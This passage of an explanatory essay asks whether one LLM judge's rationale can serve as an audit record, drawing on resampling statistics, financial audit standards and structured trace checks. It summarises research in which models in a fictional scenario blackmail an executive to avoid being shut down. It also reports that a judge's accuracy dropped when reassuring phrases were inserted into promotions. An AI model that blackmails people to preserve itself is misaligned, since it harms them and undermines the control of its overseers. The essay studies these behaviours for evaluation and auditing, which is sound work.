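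The rise fits a model that is faithful only at random, although they say it doesn't and read it as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete. If each run has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. If the chance per run is 0.5%, the result is only about 8%, which would look almost flat. The curves therefore show how often models mention each hint, but not why they otherwise leave it out. The exact rates are also uncertain, because only 36% of the mentions the detector flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

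### What resampling can and cannot reveal

Resampling can reveal an influence that most rationales omit. If one run in ten mentions the professor, a developer who reads 16 rationales will probably learn that the professor might matter, while someone who reads only one probably won't. Resampling can also expose false claims, such as the conflicting word counts in *The Stability Trap*, though a false claim may still have led the judge to its verdict.

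Rerunning a judge cannot reveal an influence that is the same on every run and never appears in its rationale. A judge that always picks the longer answer and cites its accuracy as the reason would look perfectly consistent after a thousand runs. The lengths of the answers never change between those runs, so finding the bias requires changing the answers.

A correlation between rationales and verdicts does not show that the rationales are faithful. Suppose that runs that discuss the ads' length usually end in B, and runs that discuss the "in advance" idea usually end in A. The rationale may have led to the verdict, or the judge may have favoured one ad from the start and chosen reasons to match. To test this, a developer can copy the rationales from several runs, remove their conclusions, and have the judge generate many verdicts from each one. If different rationales lead to different verdicts,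 the text of the rationale influences the verdict.

If the verdict is always B whatever the rationale, the rationale may have no effect on the verdict. But a judge that faithfully reported whichever fault it checked could produce the same pattern, because ad A both breaks the length limit and omits the product's name, and either fault could be enough to reject it.

Testing a rationale by editing an answer also requires repeated runs on the original answer as a baseline. Suppose a judge picks B in 19 of 20 runs and always says that A is too long. Removing the hashtags from A brings all four of its slogans under 100 characters. If B wins only 6 of 20 new runs, the edit clearly mattered. If B still wins 19, A's length wasn't necessary for the verdict, although it might have been sufficient. The edit changes more than the length, though, because the human expert had also objected to the hashtags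 themselves.

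## Whether a single rationale can serve as an audit record

Repeated runs and edited answers can reveal a lot about a judge, but a company may have stored only the one rationale that came with the verdict. Whether that is enough depends on what a later reader needs to establish. Financial auditing is a useful comparison because outsiders also have to rely on auditors' judgments, and the profession has detailed rules about which records to keep.

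### What an audit record has to allow

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, defines audit documentation as the written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions. The main test is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work could understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

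Auditors have to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion and record disagreements within the team. The more judgment a conclusion takes, the more they have to write down. Once the file is complete, nobody may delete anything from it, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason. The PCAOB says that proper documentation should support each initialled step on a checklist. A rationale stating that an ad is over 100 characters is like an initialled step, because it gives the result without the count.

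*AS 1215* requires only that a second auditor be able to follow and check the first auditor's work, not that the second auditor reach the same conclusion or give the same reasons.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI systems. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt template and sampling settings were in use, and who had approved them. Each entry in the proposed log includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Deleting the newest entries would leave a valid chain, so someone also needs to keep a copy or a timestamp elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that this gives traceability "but not causal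 explanation", so the bank could identify the system that gave the bad advice but would still have to work out why it did.

A single rationale falls well short of both standards. It doesn't include the full prompt, the model version or the settings, and it can't show whether another run would have reached a different verdict. A company can easily store the missing details of the run, but it is harder to tell whether the stated reasons explain the decision.

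### The argument against a single rationale

The case against relying on one rationale has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An audit record must show why the decision came out as it did.
2. Reasons show this only if they would recur when the decision is repeated.
3. Judges' reasons often do not recur.
4. So a single rationale is not an adequate audit record.

In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) tested judges that decide whether cryptoasset promotions follow two principles of the UK's financial regulator. Sarkar considers a verdict auditable only if it comes with an exactly reproducible, ranked list of what contributed to it, which a written rationale doesn't provide.

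The argument is hard to assess because "why the decision came out as it did" can mean several things. An auditor might want to know what happened in this run, how the judge tends to decide, or whether it treated this item fairly. In this run of the Tips example, the judge wrote a particular text and chose ad B. Its tendency is how often it chooses B and which reasons it usually gives. It treated ad A fairly if A lost on its merits rather than because of its position, an irrelevant label or an unlucky draw.

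The first premise is reasonable as long as "why" doesn't mean a full account of what went on inside the judge. Financial auditors' files contain evidence and procedures that another person can check, not a full account of the auditor's thinking.

### A record of one event need not be repeatable

A stored rationale can serve as a record of a single run even if the judge might reason differently when rerun, just as minutes record a single meeting. This matters in training because the logged run set the reward. A developer who finds that a model has started filling its ads with emoji needs to see the runs that rewarded emoji, since later runs in which the judge ignores emoji wouldn't change what the model learned.

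A rationale can also be accurate about its own run without recurring in other runs, as in the earlier example of a judge that checks one requirement at random. The second premise is therefore false if the auditor wants to know what happened in one particular run.

Even then, the rationale shows only what the judge wrote, which may not be what produced the verdict. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé-screening systems, checks whether a system's stated assessments match the résumé and the permissions in force, but doesn't claim that the explanations reflect the model's internal computation.

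The second premise is nearly true by definition if the auditor wants to know how the judge tends to decide, because a tendency is a frequency across runs. If a judge picks B in 60% of runs, chance is part of the reason B won in a given run, and no single rationale can show that. A single rationale is more like a transcript of one member's speech than like minutes, which usually record the vote as well as the discussion.

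Recurrence also has some bearing on fairness. The writer of ad A could reasonably complain if the verdict against it was close to random, even if the rationale was sensible. But a consistent judge can still be biased, so recurrence doesn't prove fairness.

### Several good reasons for one verdict

The third premise is true of some judges and tasks, but it is easy to overstate. Shergadwala warns that an auditor who looked only at the steady verdicts would think the judges were ready for use, but much of the variation in the judges' rationales may have been harmless.

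A judge can also give different reasons in different runs without making an error. If it rejects ad A for its length in one run and for the missing name in another, the two reasons don't contradict each other and can be equally valid.

Variation between rationales is still a problem for anyone who keeps only one. If the stored rationale mentions only the ad's length, the writer might shorten the ad, resubmit it and lose again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) measured this problem by having twenty models explain why requests were denied, when each denial had several reasons. An explanation counted as useful if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed.

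Three judge models then rated whether the stated reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. In a random pair with one of each, the useful explanation got the higher rating only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers instead asked one judge, Luna, whether the suggested change would work, the figure was about 96%. A rationale may therefore be incomplete even if an auditor has confirmed that it is true.

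### People vary too

If a judge's rationale is unfit for the record because its reasons vary, people's rationales might be unfit too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times on 51 of 75 pairs (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

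On these figures, people are no steadier than many judges. Yagubyan's two judges would give a different verdict on roughly one rerun in five, while these people changed their preference on about one pair in three. But the studies used different material, three days is long enough for someone's taste to change, and moving to "about the same" counted as a change. With 75 pairs, the true share of unchanged preferences could be from about 57% to 78%, and the range is probably wider because each person judged several pairs.

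People are more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and their scores never changed by more than one point.

People's reasons differ as well. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the points that peer reviewers raised about the same paper. The average overlap between two reviewers was 28.58% for a group of Nature journals and 35.25% for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For rejected ICLR papers it was 43.80%, probably because those papers had more obvious faults. One person reviewing a paper twice would probably be more consistent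 than two different reviewers.

Written reasons can also leave out how close a decision was, much as a single rationale leaves out the vote share. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators chose between two responses and selected a reason, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". The selected reason was only weakly related to whether annotators agreed with each other (p = 0.055, just short of the usual significance threshold). Those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed more often, but a written reason doesn't record that hesitation.

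Varying reasons alone therefore can't disqualify a record, because few human decisions would then have an adequate one. But institutions rarely rely on one person's stated reasons alone. An auditor's file also contains the evidence, the reviewer's name and any disagreements, and under *AS 1215* an oral explanation can't later make up for missing evidence. A reasoning judge is also much easier to test than a person. A company can run it 20 times on the same item, and each run has no memory of the earlier verdicts, so it is reasonable to expect the record of an important decision to show how much the judge varies.

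### What *Thought Branches* found

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one reasoning trace is not enough to determine what caused a model's decision, because the model could have taken many other paths. They stop a trace at a chosen sentence and have the model continue from there many times.

In an invented example, a judge's trace on the Tips ads includes the sentence "A never names the product". When the judge continues from just after that sentence, it picks B in 92 of 100 runs. When it continues from just before the sentence and writes something different instead, it picks B in 88 of 100. The sentence seems to matter little, but the judge may have mentioned the missing name again later in the trace.

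Macar and colleagues therefore resample each time the idea comes back, until it stays out of the trace. If B then wins only 55 of 100 runs, the missing name mattered a great deal. They measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_k$ is the probability of verdict $k$ with the sentence and $p'_k$ the probability without it, the effect is

$$D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p'_k \ln \frac{p'_k}{p_k}$$

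This is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. In the example, it is about 0.01 when the idea can return and 0.49 when it can't.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and continued each trace 100 times from every sentence. Some traces included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing that idea took about one to four attempts and hardly changed the outcome, with an effect of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Someone who read a single trace could easily have concluded that self-preservation was the motive.

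This test is imperfect because the traces in which an idea stays absent may differ in other ways. For example, a judge already leaning towards A may be less likely to mention A's faults. Such differences would usually make a sentence look more important than it is, so the near-zero result for self-preservation is fairly convincing, though Macar and colleagues call it suggestive rather than definitive.

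Their study of résumés is closer to judging. The small model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. For each of eight résumés, the researchers changed only the name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and generated 500 traces per version. They grouped similar sentences and measured how much the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified strongly favoured a "no" across many traces. A "no" followed the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" 99% of the time, but that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the answer.

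Traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender, so a single trace would have shown no sign of bias. Across many traces, some kinds of sentence appeared more often for White men and others for Black women, and these differences correlated weakly (0.25) with the sentences' effects on the decision. In a separate regression, the differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between the two groups' interview rates, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

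These results apply only partly to judges. Screening a résumé is a kind of pointwise judging, and the study shows that sampling many traces can reveal unfair treatment that one trace would not show. But the researchers chose the model and the eight résumés because the answers varied, with "yes" given 46.3% of the time on average. Resampling would reveal much less about a verdict that never changes. The method also requires access to the reasoning trace and a way to continue it from any sentence, which customers of a model with hidden reasoning usually don't have. And because it tests what influences a model's decisions, it doesn't undermine using one trace as a record of what the model wrote on one occasion.

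### How much one rationale shows

One rationale reveals little about a judge's usual reasons. A reason that appears in fewer than 5% of runs has less than a 5% chance of appearing in any single run. So if the one stored rationale cites the ad's length, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that this reason appears in at least 5% of runs.

Even this calculation is too generous unless the auditor named the reason before reading the rationale. Suppose a judge picks one of 100 reasons at random in each run. Each reason appears in 1% of runs, but every run cites one of them, so an auditor who claimed that the cited reason appears in at least 5% of runs would be wrong every time.

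A missing reason is similar. If a reason appears in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that it is absent from all $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest share that is still plausible:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A reason that never came up in 20 runs may still appear in up to 13.9% of runs in the long run (the 95% upper limit). The table gives the limits for other numbers of runs.

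| Runs | If every run cites the reason | If no run cites it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% | At most 95% |
| 5 | At least 55% | At most 45% |
| 20 | At least 86% | At most 14% |
| 59 | At least 95% | At most 5% |

These limits assume independent runs of one model version at the same settings, with the temperature above 0 so that the runs aren't nearly identical.

### A sample record

A fuller record for the Tips comparison might look like this, with invented results.

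| Part of the record | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full instruction with its version number, the request and both ads | What happened in this run |
| Judge | Exact model version, not an alias | What happened in this run |
| Settings | Temperature 1, reasoning on, no fixed seed | What happened in this run |
| Run that set the reward | Run 1, with its date, verdict (B) and full rationale | What happened in this run |
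| Vote share | B won 17 of 20 runs, including run 1 | How the judge tends to decide |
| Dissenting rationales | Full text of the three runs that chose A | How the judge tends to decide |
| Order test | B won 16 of 20 further runs with the ads swapped | Whether the judge treated the ads fairly |
| Software checks | A has 131 characters and never contains "Tips"; B has 88 and does | Whether the judge treated the ads fairly |
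| People responsible | Who ran the judge, who sorted the reasons and who reviewed the file | Who can answer for the record |

The record also lists how often each reason appeared in the first 20 runs.

| Reason | 17 runs that chose B | 3 runs that chose A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| A is over the limit | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| B leaves out the "in advance" idea | 4 | 3 | 7 |

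Suppose the rationale from run 1 mentions only the length. A reader with no other record would miss the judge's most common reason and would not learn that all three dissents objected to the missing "in advance" idea. B's 17 wins in 20 runs also show that the verdict was fairly secure but not certain, since B's long-run share is probably between 62% and 97%.

The reason counts show what the judge tends to write, which may differ from what drives its verdict, as the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" showed. Still, another reader seems more likely to notice the reasons that the judge gives frequently. In the peer reviews that Liang and colleagues studied, GPT-4 independently made 11.39% of the points that one Nature reviewer raised, but 31.67% of those that three or more raised.

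A company that keeps 20 rationales could defend a verdict by quoting whichever one sounds best. The record should identify the run that counted, and the company should decide the number of runs in advance. If it adds repeat runs later, it should date them and explain why it added them, as *AS 1215* requires for additions to an auditor's file.

### What the record costs

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), two judges used 484,328 and 566,082 tokens over 612 calls each, or about 790 and 925 tokens per call. At that rate, the 40 runs in the sample record would use roughly 32,000 to 37,000 tokens, and a judge that writes long reasoning traces would need many more. That is little computing for a disputed exam grade, but doing the same for every comparison in a training run would multiply a developer's token use for judging by 40.

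A cheaper plan is to store the prompt, model version, settings and rationale for every verdict, but rerun only a random sample and any disputed verdicts. Rerunning one in every 1,000 comparisons 39 times would add about 4% to the cost of judging. The random sample would show how the judge tends to decide, but not whether it was fair to an item outside the sample. Disputed verdicts can be rerun only while the provider still offers that model version.

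Full records raise privacy concerns too, since the answers may contain personal information. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little raw text as possible. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that records the model, temperature and seed but by default stores only hashes of each prompt and response. A hash can later prove that a text is unchanged, but nobody can read the reasons from it, so an outside reviewer would still need the text, perhaps under restricted access.

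### Checking the reasoning directly

Software can check some claims in a rationale, such as how long an ad is, without rerunning the judge, but it can't settle whether a slogan is powerful.

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply software checks to the reasoning steps as well. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning as named steps, each with stated inputs and outputs. This trace looks like Python code but is not executed. To calculate a medical risk score, for example, the model lists the scoring rules, finds the patient data for each rule, applies the rule and adds up the points. Short programs then check the trace, for instance by comparing the number of rules listed with the number applied.

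| Check | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model applied every rule once | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| The model added up the rules' results correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| The model did the arithmetic in a formula correctly | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

The first two checks, on tasks with scoring rules, identified traces that were much more likely to end in a wrong answer. But more than half of the traces that passed were also wrong, so passing is weak evidence that the result is right. The arithmetic check, on separate tasks that use formulas, made no difference to accuracy, probably because an answer could be slightly off and still count as correct.

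Without any reruns, one structured trace can show that a model skipped a rule even when its answer is right, which is useful in an audit record. The trace doesn't prove that the answer depended on the steps, because the model itself wrote the outputs in the trace.

Leng and colleagues also looked for unusual traces by modelling which steps tend to follow which. On the formula tasks, accuracy was 72% for the least typical third of traces and 97% for the most typical third. The method needs only one run per item, so a developer could use it to choose which verdicts to rerun. However, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tasks with scoring rules, the more typical traces were less accurate, although the difference could have been due to chance.

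Sarkar's alternative replaces the written rationale with a calculation. It scores a promotion by its similarity to approved and disapproved examples, so an auditor can remove any example and see exactly how the score changes. But this is of little use because the versions Sarkar tested were no better than guessing. They were right only 50% to 54% of the time, while a language-model judge was right 74% of the time on one principle and 96% on the other.

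The language-model judge's accuracy on one principle fell from 74% to 27% when Sarkar inserted reassuring phrases into promotions that broke the rules. Rerunning the judge on the original promotions would not have exposed this weakness.

Structured checks suit judges that apply a fixed procedure, such as a marking scheme or a safety policy. Leng and colleagues wrote their checks by hand for two kinds of medical calculation. A judge choosing the better of two short stories has no agreed steps to follow, so a program could confirm that the judge considered plot and style but not that it weighed them sensibly.
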